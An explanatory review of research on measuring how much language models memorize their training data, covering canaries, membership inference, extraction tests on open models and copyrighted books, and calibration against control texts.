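Canaries made of random tokens gave a weaker signal than odd-sounding emails that the researchers had generated with Gemma itself, unless each random string appeared 30 times. Random tokens are the least predictable text, but with so few adjustable weights, the model had trouble learning them. Very strange emails worked best for membership tests, while more natural ones worked best for getting the model to complete a canary from its first 50 tokens.

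Mitchell and colleagues then repeated the audit on a smaller version of Gemma, with a little differential-privacy noise added during training. They set the warning level at a test that catches 75% of members while flagging 25% of non-members, and only the emails written by Gemma reached it. An auditor using any older type of canary would have passed the model as safe. In an earlier experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the exposure of a nine-digit canary dropped from 31 to 2.8 when they trained with so little noise that the formal epsilon was a billion. The drop may mean that a little noise greatly reduces leakage, as they concluded, but the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues shows that noise can also make one kind of canary miss a leak that another kind still detects.

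Keeping the model private and publishing only its generated text does not remove the risk either. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails with the fine-tuned model, trained a second model on them, and could still detect many of the original canaries, though much less reliably than from the first model. (One line of their pseudocode seems to add the canaries directly to the second model's training data, which would invalidate the test, but this is probably a mistake in the pseudocode, since the text describes no such step.) At ten copies each, the canaries replaced 6.4% of the training emails, probably more than a company would accept in a real product.

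Google's VaultGemma is the clearest example of a language model with a formal privacy guarantee. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained this 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with differential privacy, at an ε of no more than 2 and a very small δ. When they prompted it with 50 tokens from training documents, they detected no exact or approximate memorization of the next 50 tokens.

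The guarantee is more informative than that test because it limits what any membership test can achieve. At ε = 2, a membership test with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most about 7.4% of members. A model can fail to recite anything and still reveal who is in its training data, as the models in Morris and colleagues' experiments did. But VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a fact about someone appears in ten sequences, the epsilon that covers all ten could be as high as 20, which is a very weak guarantee.

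### Membership inference with reference models

Membership inference can also target texts that nobody planted. The simplest test flags any text to which the model gives a high probability, but it will flag a nursery rhyme or a standard legal notice whether or not that copy was in the training data. A better test compares the probability with what the model would have assigned if it had not been trained on the text.

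*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) introduced the likelihood ratio attack, which uses reference models to test whether a text was in a model's training data. The investigator trains many models on similar data, some with the text and some without it, and records the score each model gives the text. The scores from each group form roughly a bell curve. The investigator then checks which curve better fits the score from the model under test.

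Suppose the reference models trained on a passage give it an average log-probability of −100, and the others average −110, with scores in both groups normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If the model under test gives −98, that score is about 16 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second. The distributions overlap enough that the test will often be wrong. The investigator can require a higher ratio before classifying a passage as a member, which reduces false positives but misses more members.

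Researchers often summarize a test's performance as the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This average can hide a serious leak. A test that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else scores 0.5005, even though those few people have lost their privacy completely. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or less. Anyone who wants to use the result as an accusation also needs a low false-positive rate.

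*Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested the likelihood ratio attack on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack beat guessing, but its score stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, with a single pass through the training data. The paper also found that a text's vulnerability to the membership test did not reliably indicate how easily it could be extracted. This makes sense for text with many copies. If a famous speech appears 500 times in the training data, a model will probably recite it with or without a 501st copy, so a test for that one copy will fail even though the speech is easy to extract.

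### Can a membership test prove that a model trained on a text?

Some published tests report far better scores than this, but the comparison behind them is often faulty. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) review the dispute in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. In one popular benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles from before the model's training and the non-members are articles from after it. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues found that, on benchmarks like this one, a program that looked only at which words an article contained could separate the two groups almost perfectly without using the model, because new articles mention new events. When Duan and colleagues instead took both groups from the same collection, most tests did little better than guessing, although critics objected that this set-up deliberately removed differences that a real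 attacker could use.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) draws the stronger conclusion stated in its title. If a newspaper claims that a company trained on one of its articles and offers a high membership score as evidence, the score supports the claim only if a model that had not trained on the article would rarely score as high. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model without the article, which only the company can do. The newspaper could test other articles that the company didn't use, but they may differ in date, subject or style, and any of these could change the score. The newspaper therefore can't establish the false-positive rate, even if the test was accurate on a benchmark.

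I find no good answer to this for an ordinary article, short of finding controls that really do match it.

 

Planting random text provides the missing false-positive rate. Before publishing, the newspaper could generate a million random codes, hide one in the article and keep the rest secret. A model that had not trained on the published code would have a one-in-a-million chance of ranking it first, whatever data or method the company used. Zhang and colleagues recommend this design. The test proves only that the model trained on a copy of the code, so the newspaper would also have to show that the code was unlikely to have reached the training data without the article.

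In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid made-up sequences in documents used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Medium-length traps went undetected even with 100 copies. Traps of 100 tokens with 1,000 copies gave a detection score of 0.75, which is well above guessing but far from certainty for any single trap. An author would have to repeat the trap many times in one work or across many works, and a developer who removes duplicate text before training could delete most of the copies without looking for traps.

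### Membership tests as a filter

A membership test may be more useful for checking extracted text. Someone who gives a model the start of a training document can generate several continuations, but then has to decide which, if any, matches the document. Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether membership tests help with this, using GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 1,000 passages from its training data. For each passage, they gave the model 50 tokens, generated 20 candidates for the next 50 and ranked the candidates with eleven scores.

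The more elaborate tests hardly improved the ranking. Choosing the candidate with the highest probability gave the exact text for 50.8% of the passages, and the best alternative did so for 51.0%. Model size mattered far more, with success rising from about 20% at 125 million parameters to about 71% at 6 billion.

The tests did better at deciding whether the top candidate was correct. The best test compares the probability of the continuation with and without the true opening before it. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 40.9% of the correct extractions, compared with 37.2% for plain probability. Applied to the 1,000 passages, it would accept about 208 correct continuations and 25 wrong ones. This would raise the share of correct answers from 51% to about 89%, but the filter would reject some 300 genuine extractions.

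These passages came from a benchmark whose designers chose text that was fairly easy to extract. If only 1% of the top candidates were correct, a filter with the same error rates would accept about four correct continuations and 50 wrong ones. A filter that works well on the benchmark could therefore produce mostly false claims on ordinary documents.

Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails that contained phone numbers. When a number appeared in one training example, Llama 3.2 1B completed it correctly from the preceding text 33.5% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B did so 44.8% of the time. With five copies, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. The models went through the data three times, so even a number with one copy came up three times. Because the phone numbers were real, some may also have appeared in other emails or in the models' original training data, a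 problem that random canaries avoid.

### From planted text to natural text

These figures are hard to apply to a novel or a news article in a finished commercial model. Natural text circulates in quotations, reviews and slightly altered copies, and outsiders usually don't know how many of these were in the training data. Wei and colleagues expected their models to memorize popular books better than obscure ones, because people write more about popular books, but they found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger.

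Investigators also can't simply scale these results up to commercial models. Those models often have many more parameters than the Hubble models, which should increase memorization, but their developers also train them on far more text, which should reduce memorization of any single passage. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run used. Companies then train their models further to behave as assistants and may filter the output, and the experiments with planted text don't cover either step.

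There is some evidence that natural secrets behave like planted ones. Carlini and colleagues extracted three of the ten social security and credit card numbers they examined in the Enron emails. But each model they attacked had trained on only a few megabytes of one person's emails, so it was very different from a commercial chatbot.

A developer could get much closer to an answer by planting canaries in the training data for the released model, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and publishing the results. This would still measure the leakage of canaries, not of any particular book. Outsiders can't add canaries once a model has been trained, so they have to test it with texts that happened to be in its training data.

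## Prompting open models with the start of a known text

The usual way to test a finished model is to give it the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. In the standard version, the tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage. The model generates another 50 by greedy decoding, and the passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match the original. The extraction rate is the share of passages extracted. The tester needs a copy of the training text, so the method suits open models with a public training corpus and developers testing their own models.

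The test comes from work by Katherine Lee and colleagues on duplicated training text and from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. Carlini's team always checked whether a model reproduced the last 50 tokens of a passage, but varied how many of the preceding tokens they gave it as a prompt. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the test passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

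Both figures are far above the rate for the training data as a whole. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports an overall rate of roughly 1% for the same family of models, GPT-Neo, and similar results for Google's PaLM and MADLAD-400. Carlini and colleagues found higher rates because they sampled text at different levels of repetition, so passages with many copies, which models memorize best, made up much more of their test set than of the training data.

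### Rates that developers report

Some developers run this test before they release a model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives these averages, weighted by how common each kind of text was in the training data:

| Model | English, 50 tokens | All text, 50 tokens | All text, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26% | 0.24% | 1.11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60% | 0.55% | 3.56% |
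| Llama 3 405B | 1.13% | 1.03% | 3.91% |

The largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and reproduced about four times as many of the English passages. Meta calls the rates low and roughly on par with Llama 2. Even so, 1.03% of 15 trillion training tokens would be about 150 billion tokens, although much of that is probably repeated boilerplate.

The last column is odd, because a longer passage should be harder to reproduce. Longer prompts may be the reason, since Meta varied the length of both the prompt and the continuation, but Meta doesn't explain the result in its report. The 1,000-token rates are therefore hard to compare with the others.

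Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) uses the 50-token test and adds a looser measure, approximate memorization, which counts continuations within an edit distance of 10%. On average, approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization, so exact matching alone would have missed about 96% of the cases. Gemma 3 memorized much less than all the earlier Gemma and Gemini models compared, but the report shows the rates only in a chart with a logarithmic scale. Google also scanned Gemma 3's memorized outputs for personal information, using a tool that tends to flag too much, and found none.

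Sinha and colleagues later ran the test with about a million training passages and found that exact memorization had fallen over time across the ordinary Gemma models, which they attributed to changes in architecture and training. VaultGemma, their model trained with differential privacy, produced no matches even though it used the older Gemma 2 recipe. No matches in a million random passages would put the true rate below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence.

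These figures for Meta's and Google's models are not directly comparable. Meta weighted its results by how common each kind of text was, while Google sampled evenly across its collections, and the two companies trained on different data.

### What a single attempt can miss

A yes/no result from greedy decoding can be wrong about how easily a text can be extracted. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. For the first 36 tokens of the continuation, the correct token was always the model's first choice. The 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different token and never returned to the text, which the standard test counts as a failure. Given the correct 37th token, every remaining token was again the model's first choice. When sampling from the 40 most likely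 tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the passage in full.

Hayes and colleagues propose a definition that takes repeated attempts into account. A text is (n, p)-extractable if n attempts have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once. If q is the text's generation probability, the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

Solving for n gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

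If q is 1% and p is 95%, the right-hand side is log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99, or about 298.1, so it takes 299 attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is only about 63%.

With an open model, the tester can calculate q directly and put it into the formula instead of making the 299 attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the observed frequencies agreed with the calculated ones.

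They then measured 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, again sampling from the 40 most likely tokens:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Maximum with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Under this sampling rule, a passage has a probability of zero if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40. In principle, the maximum includes every other passage, however unlikely. After half a million attempts per passage, only 4.4% of the emails had a 90% chance of having come out of the smaller model, compared with 0.3% of emails from outside its training data. An attacker with a realistic budget would therefore get much less than 9%.

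Greedy decoding can also overstate how much a model leaks to ordinary users. If every correct token is the model's first choice, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time. But if each of those tokens has a probability of 0.9, sampling reproduces a fifty-token passage only about once in two hundred attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, matching the greedy extraction rate takes more than 169 sampling attempts per passage if a passage counts as extracted only when the chance of producing it at least once is 99.9% or higher. If a 50% chance is enough, it takes more than 17.

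The choice of method can change which of two models looks safer. Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B were trained on the same collection of text, and Pythia had the higher extraction rate with greedy decoding. But with repeated sampling at the same p, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every n.

Hayes and colleagues recommend no values for n and p because the right ones depend on the information at risk. An attacker who can check card numbers elsewhere can discard many wrong answers, so even a low probability matters. A developer may accept that a model produces a stock phrase nearly every time. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could also limit the number of queries so that an attacker can make fewer than the n needed for extraction.

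### Scoring a near miss

The standard test gives no credit for a continuation that differs from the original by one comma. There are several ways to score partial recovery, and they can disagree. Take this invented sentence of twelve words, with each word standing in for a token:

*The keeper lit the lamp at dusk and rowed home through fog*

Suppose one model produces *The old keeper lit the lamp at dusk and rowed home through* (output A), and another produces *The keeper lit a lamp at dawn and rowed back through fog* (output B).

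| Score | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No |
| Correct words in the correct position | 1 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Longest unbroken match | 10 words | 3 words |
| Edit distance | 2 | 3 |

Output A scores very low on the number of correct positions (k of n tokens), because the extra word "old" shifts everything after it. The number of wrong positions, 11 for A and 3 for B, is called the Hamming distance. The longest match favours A just as strongly, and B scores almost nothing although it has most of the wording. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It sensibly counts the extra word as one error, but it gives "dawn" in place of "dusk" the same weight as "a" in place of "the".

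Output A is stronger evidence of memorization, since ten consecutive words are much harder to produce by chance than four short fragments. A reader who cares about what was disclosed might still prefer to know that B got the time of day wrong. Neither score captures both memorization and disclosure, so a report on partial recovery should give the longest match as well as the edit distance.

A tester can turn a distance into a yes/no result by dividing it by the length of the text and choosing a cutoff, as described in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025). If the distance counts tokens, Google's 10% cutoff allows five edits in a 50-token continuation. For longer outputs, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) use near-verbatim recall in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. This measure joins nearby matching blocks, drops the short ones and divides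 the number of matched words by the length of the original.

Checking one greedy continuation against a cutoff takes little compute, but finding the total probability of all acceptable variants is much harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions. The tester could sample continuations and count the close ones, but if the true probability is 0.1%, a reliable estimate needs about 100,000 samples per passage.

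Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a shortcut that takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. Their program builds the continuation one token at a time. At each step it extends every partial version with its 40 most likely next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the last token, it discards all remaining candidates more than five edits from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of acceptable variants, because the program may have dropped some of them at earlier steps.

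The shortcut works because a memorized text can contain only a few tokens that the model doesn't rank as most likely. Each such token has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them bring the continuation's probability below 0.1%. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can therefore contain at most nine.

Cooper and colleagues applied four success rules to OLMo 2 32B, an open model, using the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

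| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% with sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest rate is about four times the lowest, even though the model and the text are the same. All four rates are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Articles too recent to be in the training data scored close to zero.

Llama 2 70B showed a similar pattern with *The Great Gatsby*. Cooper and colleagues could extract 4,324 overlapping passages at least approximately, but an exact-match rule would have missed 1,606 of them. For one of the missed passages, the exact text had a probability below 0.1%, while close variants had a combined probability of about 78%. A typical variant differed only by a space after a dash. The model may have trained on several editions of the novel, so an exact-match test can fail because the tester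 has a different edition.

### Whole books

Authors usually want to know about one particular work, and an average over random passages gives little information about that. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 14 models on 200 individual books. They picked 100 at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. They chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta.

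For each book, they moved a 100-token window from beginning to end, ten characters at a time. At each position, they calculated the probability that the model would produce the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one 50-token continuation whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. The lowest threshold they used was 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts.

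| Model and book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, first *Harry Potter* novel | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, first *Harry Potter* novel | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, first *Harry Potter* novel | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models were trained on Books3. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96% of the *Harry Potter* novel, although it memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. A company could truthfully report the 0.6% figure while its model held nearly all of some famous novels.

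Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even with this model. Popular books tended to have higher coverage, but models of similar size differed widely. For *The Alchemist*, coverage was about 49% with Llama 3.1 70B, 6% with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% with DeepSeek's 67B model. Newer Llama models typically memorized more of a given book than older ones of the same size. Google reports the opposite trend for Gemma, so newer models don't reliably memorize less.

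Short prompts can also understate how much of a book is extractable. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage with Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But some sections of other books could not be extracted at any prompt length tested, and in books published after training ended, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

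Coverage overstates how much a user could get in one go. A 50-token continuation is about 200 characters long, so each character falls inside about twenty overlapping continuations and counts as covered if any one of them passes. In principle, a book could have full coverage even if only one continuation in twenty passed. Every prompt is also taken from the book, so anyone assembling a copy this way would already need at least half of it.

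The *Harry Potter* novel is an exception because Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of it from the first few words. Cooper and colleagues fed the model's own output back to it, replacing its end-of-text signals with chapter headings. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They chose this book because the window test had already shown very high probabilities throughout, and they caution that it is not representative.

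*Memorization* (2025), another study of books, also had models continue from their own output. It compared the generated text with the original using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. By this measure, Llama 3 70B memorized the most and Llama 3.1 70B noticeably less, though the two had similar results in the window test. The methods can disagree because an early mistake can make the rest of a long generation diverge from the original, while the window test supplies correct text at every step.

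Similarity scores also need careful interpretation. On two books too recent to be in the training data, the chat version of Llama 3.1 scored higher than either base model. Memorization can't explain that, so some of the similarity must come from ordinary resemblance between pieces of English prose.

### Prompts from outside the training data

From tests on a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) concludes that the 50-token test is a reasonably good guide to what an attacker can extract. Although the test uses training text that an attacker usually doesn't have, it does not set an upper limit on extraction. Prompts unrelated to the training passages brought out a further 11% of memorized sequences that the test had missed.

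Barmina and colleagues measured how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They tested three open models, including OLMo 3 32B, and searched each model's training corpus for every output. When the prompts were the openings of real texts, between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs were at least 50 tokens long and copied in full from the training data. At most 0.03% were when the prompts were ordinary sentences that did not appear in the training data.

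In three of four combinations of model and corpus, models given no prompt reproduced about as much training text as they did from real openings, or more. OLMo 3 reproduced nearly three times as much, measured by near-verbatim recall. Most of the reproduced text, such as software licences, code and templates, had many copies in the corpus. An overall leakage rate may therefore mostly reflect text that few people would object to seeing, and it is weak evidence of the risk to a particular novel or letter. These were also base models, without the further training and filters of a chat service.

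### Images and diffusion language models

Exact matching rarely works for image models, because a generated picture almost never has exactly the same pixels as the original. The tester instead measures a distance between the two images and counts the generated one as a copy if the distance is below a threshold. A simple choice is the root-mean-square difference between pixels, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose a photograph shows a small black bird that covers 1% of a white background. A copy that is 0.2 darker throughout has a distance of about 0.2, but a picture of a different bird elsewhere on the same background has a distance of only about 0.14, so any threshold that accepts the copy also accepts the wrong picture.

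Copy-detection networks try to avoid this by comparing features of the image instead of pixels. Meta used one to remove duplicates from Llama 3's training images, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes. The network turned each image into 512 numbers, and two images counted as duplicates if their numbers were similar enough. The same comparison can match a model's output to a training image. It still needs a threshold, which the tester has to check on images that are similar but not copies, as with text.

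Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, often many at a time and in any order, so prompting with the opening of a text is only one way to test them for memorization. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend (n, p)-extraction to blanks anywhere in the text. They prove that if correct context always helps the model, filling the same blanks in the same order over more, smaller steps can't lower the chance of exact recovery.

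Their experiments are consistent with this. They fine-tuned models on the Enron emails and tested 3,000 email addresses, giving each model the 100 tokens before the address and allowing 10,000 attempts. At p = 50%, a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters yielded no addresses when it filled all the blanks at once and 16 when it filled them one at a time. A conventional model of the same size, trained on the same data, yielded 213. The conventional model may have had an advantage because it is trained to predict text from what comes before it, and the prompt always came before the missing text. A test with blanks in the middle of a message might narrow the gap.

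## Comparing training text with text the model never saw

Completing a training passage is evidence of memorization only if the model would probably have failed to do so without training on that passage. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 40 will usually continue to 100, whether or not that list was in its training data. Morris and colleagues describe a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and then states the 31-digit answer. A model that is good at arithmetic could produce that answer without having retained anything from the text.

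Sometimes a model reproduces text that is already in its prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat Wikipedia passages, and it reproduced about 70% of them exactly, whether or not they were in its training data.

In a method that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen text. The text counts as memorized if the string is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line, so it counted as memorized. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, so that counted as memorized too, although he made it during the 2026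 NBA Finals, long after the model's training cutoff.

One remark can't show how often the method gives false alarms. Cooper and colleagues also had to loosen its success rule, because prompts that the original program accepted often failed to produce the text. Their rule requires the tokens to have an average probability of at least 0.9, so the chance of getting the whole 23-token remark can be only 9%. The prompt for Brunson's remark also contained several of its words, unlike the prompt for Gretzky's line. But the method allows such prompts, so a text can pass even if the model never saw it. The test therefore doesn't establish that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

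### Setting the threshold from controls

Cooper and colleagues propose running the same procedure on controls, which are texts that weren't in the training data and so can't have been memorized. Controls usually date from after the training cutoff, and they should match the tested texts in source, format and length. The investigator first fixes the model, the decoding rule, the way of choosing prompts, the score and the acceptable false-positive rate. The investigator then scores the controls, sets a threshold from those scores, and claims memorization only for a text that scores above it.

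The strength of the evidence for one text is its p-value:

p = (1 + c) ÷ (N + 1)

Here N is the number of controls and c is the number of controls that score at least as high as the text under test. Suppose there are 99 controls. If the text under test is a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 texts, so its chance of ranking first is 1 in 100.

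| Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Claim at a 5% false-positive rate? | Claim at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.06 | No | No |

A claim at the 0.1% level needs at least 999 controls, so with 99 no score is high enough to support one. Ranking a canary among its possible values uses the same logic, except that the canary was chosen at random from those values, so it matches its controls exactly. This test compares many texts in one model, so it needs no extra training, unlike the likelihood ratio attack, which compares one text across many models.

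The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the investigator might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest of 99 control scores, the true false-positive rate averages 1%, but it exceeds 3% in about one experiment in twenty. The guarantee also applies to only one text at a time. Someone who tests 5,000 non-members at a 0.1% false-positive rate should expect about five false claims. Keeping the chance of any false claim below 5% with a simple correction would take about 100,000 controls.

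### Wikipedia passages

Cooper and colleagues applied this to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and generated a continuation by greedy decoding.

| Length of the ending | Members reproduced exactly | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
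|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The floor uses the same formula as the p-value, with c as the number of controls that the model reproduced. For 50-token endings, the model reproduced one control, so the floor is 2 ÷ 5,001, or 0.04%. That control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so even the 5% is too high. For 10-token endings, the model's success rate on text it never saw accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For single-token endings, the comparison is nearly worthless, since the model got 65% of members and 58% of controls right.

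These floors may be somewhat too low, because this experiment separates its groups by date, as did the faulty membership benchmark built from Wikipedia. Choosing members from the three years before the cutoff reduces the problem. But if entries from 2024 are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization, more than a quarter of the 10-token matches could be false positives. The 50-token result is more reliable, because a small difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain 37 matches against one.

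Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so Cooper and colleagues also scored each ending by its generation probability, sampling from the 40 most likely tokens. They set the threshold at the fifth-highest control score, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and subtracted that rate from the share of members above the threshold:

calibrated memorization rate = share of members above the threshold − false-positive rate

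For 10-token endings, the threshold was 0.95, because the model was almost certain of some endings it had never seen. The calibrated rate was 1.06%. For 50-token endings, the threshold was about 0.000009 and the calibrated rate was 2.64%. Longer endings therefore gave more evidence of memorization, even though the model reproduced far fewer of them. The calibrated rate for 50-token endings was also more than three times the greedy rate, because a passage can score above such a low threshold even if greedy decoding never produces it.

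A few controls that contain text from before the cutoff can greatly distort the result. A manual check found 12 such controls among the 5,000, and most of them were among the highest scorers. At the strictest level, where the threshold is the highest control score, removing the 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Such controls make the test too cautious, but it becomes too lenient if the controls are harder to predict than the texts being tested.

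With the cleaned controls and sampling from the full vocabulary, the calibrated rate at a target false-positive rate of 0.1% was 2.74% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 3.68% for the 13-billion one and 3.70% for the 32-billion one. Larger models predict all text better, which inflates their raw reproduction rates, but here each model's threshold was set separately using the same controls. The difference between the two larger models is well within the margin of error and becomes clear only at higher false-positive rates.

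### Four pairs of books

Cooper and colleagues used a different comparison for books, because an author may want to know about one novel rather than a random sample. They took four books from Books3, which Meta used to train Llama 3.1, and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to calculate the probability of every overlapping 50-token ending in both books. The highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, became the threshold for the older one.

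| Training book | Control | Threshold | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | not reported |

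A threshold of 10⁻²⁷ is so small because it is a product of 50 token probabilities. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.29, the product is about 10⁻²⁷, and at 0.38 it is about 10⁻²¹. So even in the most predictable stretch of *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the model gave the right token a probability of no more than about 0.29 on average. If the model gives each token of a 50-token memorized passage a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of 0.005, more than 24 orders of magnitude above the threshold.

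This holds only after removing quotations. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data, and a single memorized line can push the threshold close to 1. Cooper and colleagues had Claude search the web for the sources of the control books' highest-scoring passages, and they removed a passage only after a person had verified it. Since they looked for quotations only among high-scoring passages, removals could only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged. Requiring a verified source makes it harder to choose removals that favor a desired result, but it would help if other researchers repeated this step.

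Each book threshold is the highest score measured among the control windows, and it carries no certified error rate. The ranking argument applies only if the controls are interchangeable with the text under test. Neighbouring windows in a novel also share most of their words, so tens of thousands of windows amount to far fewer separate pieces of evidence. No control window can score above a threshold set this way, so the absence of false positives among the controls doesn't show that the false-positive rate is zero. Another new novel by the same author might contain a more predictable passage. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the four thresholds ranged from 10⁻³⁶ to 10⁻²², so they depend heavily on the choice of control.

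Another reason for caution near the threshold is that the training data probably contained many summaries and reviews of *The Da Vinci Code* but nothing about the new characters and events in *The Secret of Secrets*. Knowing the plot could make the older book's sentences slightly easier to predict, even if the model had not memorized them. This could matter for a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but hardly for one at 1%. The last column of the table is a reasonable check on both concerns, and most of the coverage remains there.

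Llama 3.1 was trained on *Killer Instinct*, but only one window from the book scored above the threshold, so the procedure does not flag every older book.

### Memorized text that is out of reach

Most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code* would never appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues therefore define a text as extractably memorized only if it meets two conditions:

1. Its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison.
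2. A fixed procedure generates it within n attempts with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With the illustrative values of 100,000 attempts and δ = 5%, a passage qualifies if its probability is at least about 3 in 100,000 per attempt.

| *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B | Exact | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 68.5% | 51.5% |
| Extractable within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% | 18.7% |

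So more than half of the book is memorized in their sense but not extractable word for word. The near-verbatim figure of 51.5% is lower than the 68.5%, even though the looser rule should accept more. This is because the near-verbatim method calculates only a lower bound, which misses much of the probability when passages are very unlikely.

The budget is generous to the attacker because it applies to each passage separately and every prompt is 50 tokens of the book itself. Testing every passage in a book with as many passages as *The Great Gatsby* could take up to 2.7 billion attempts.

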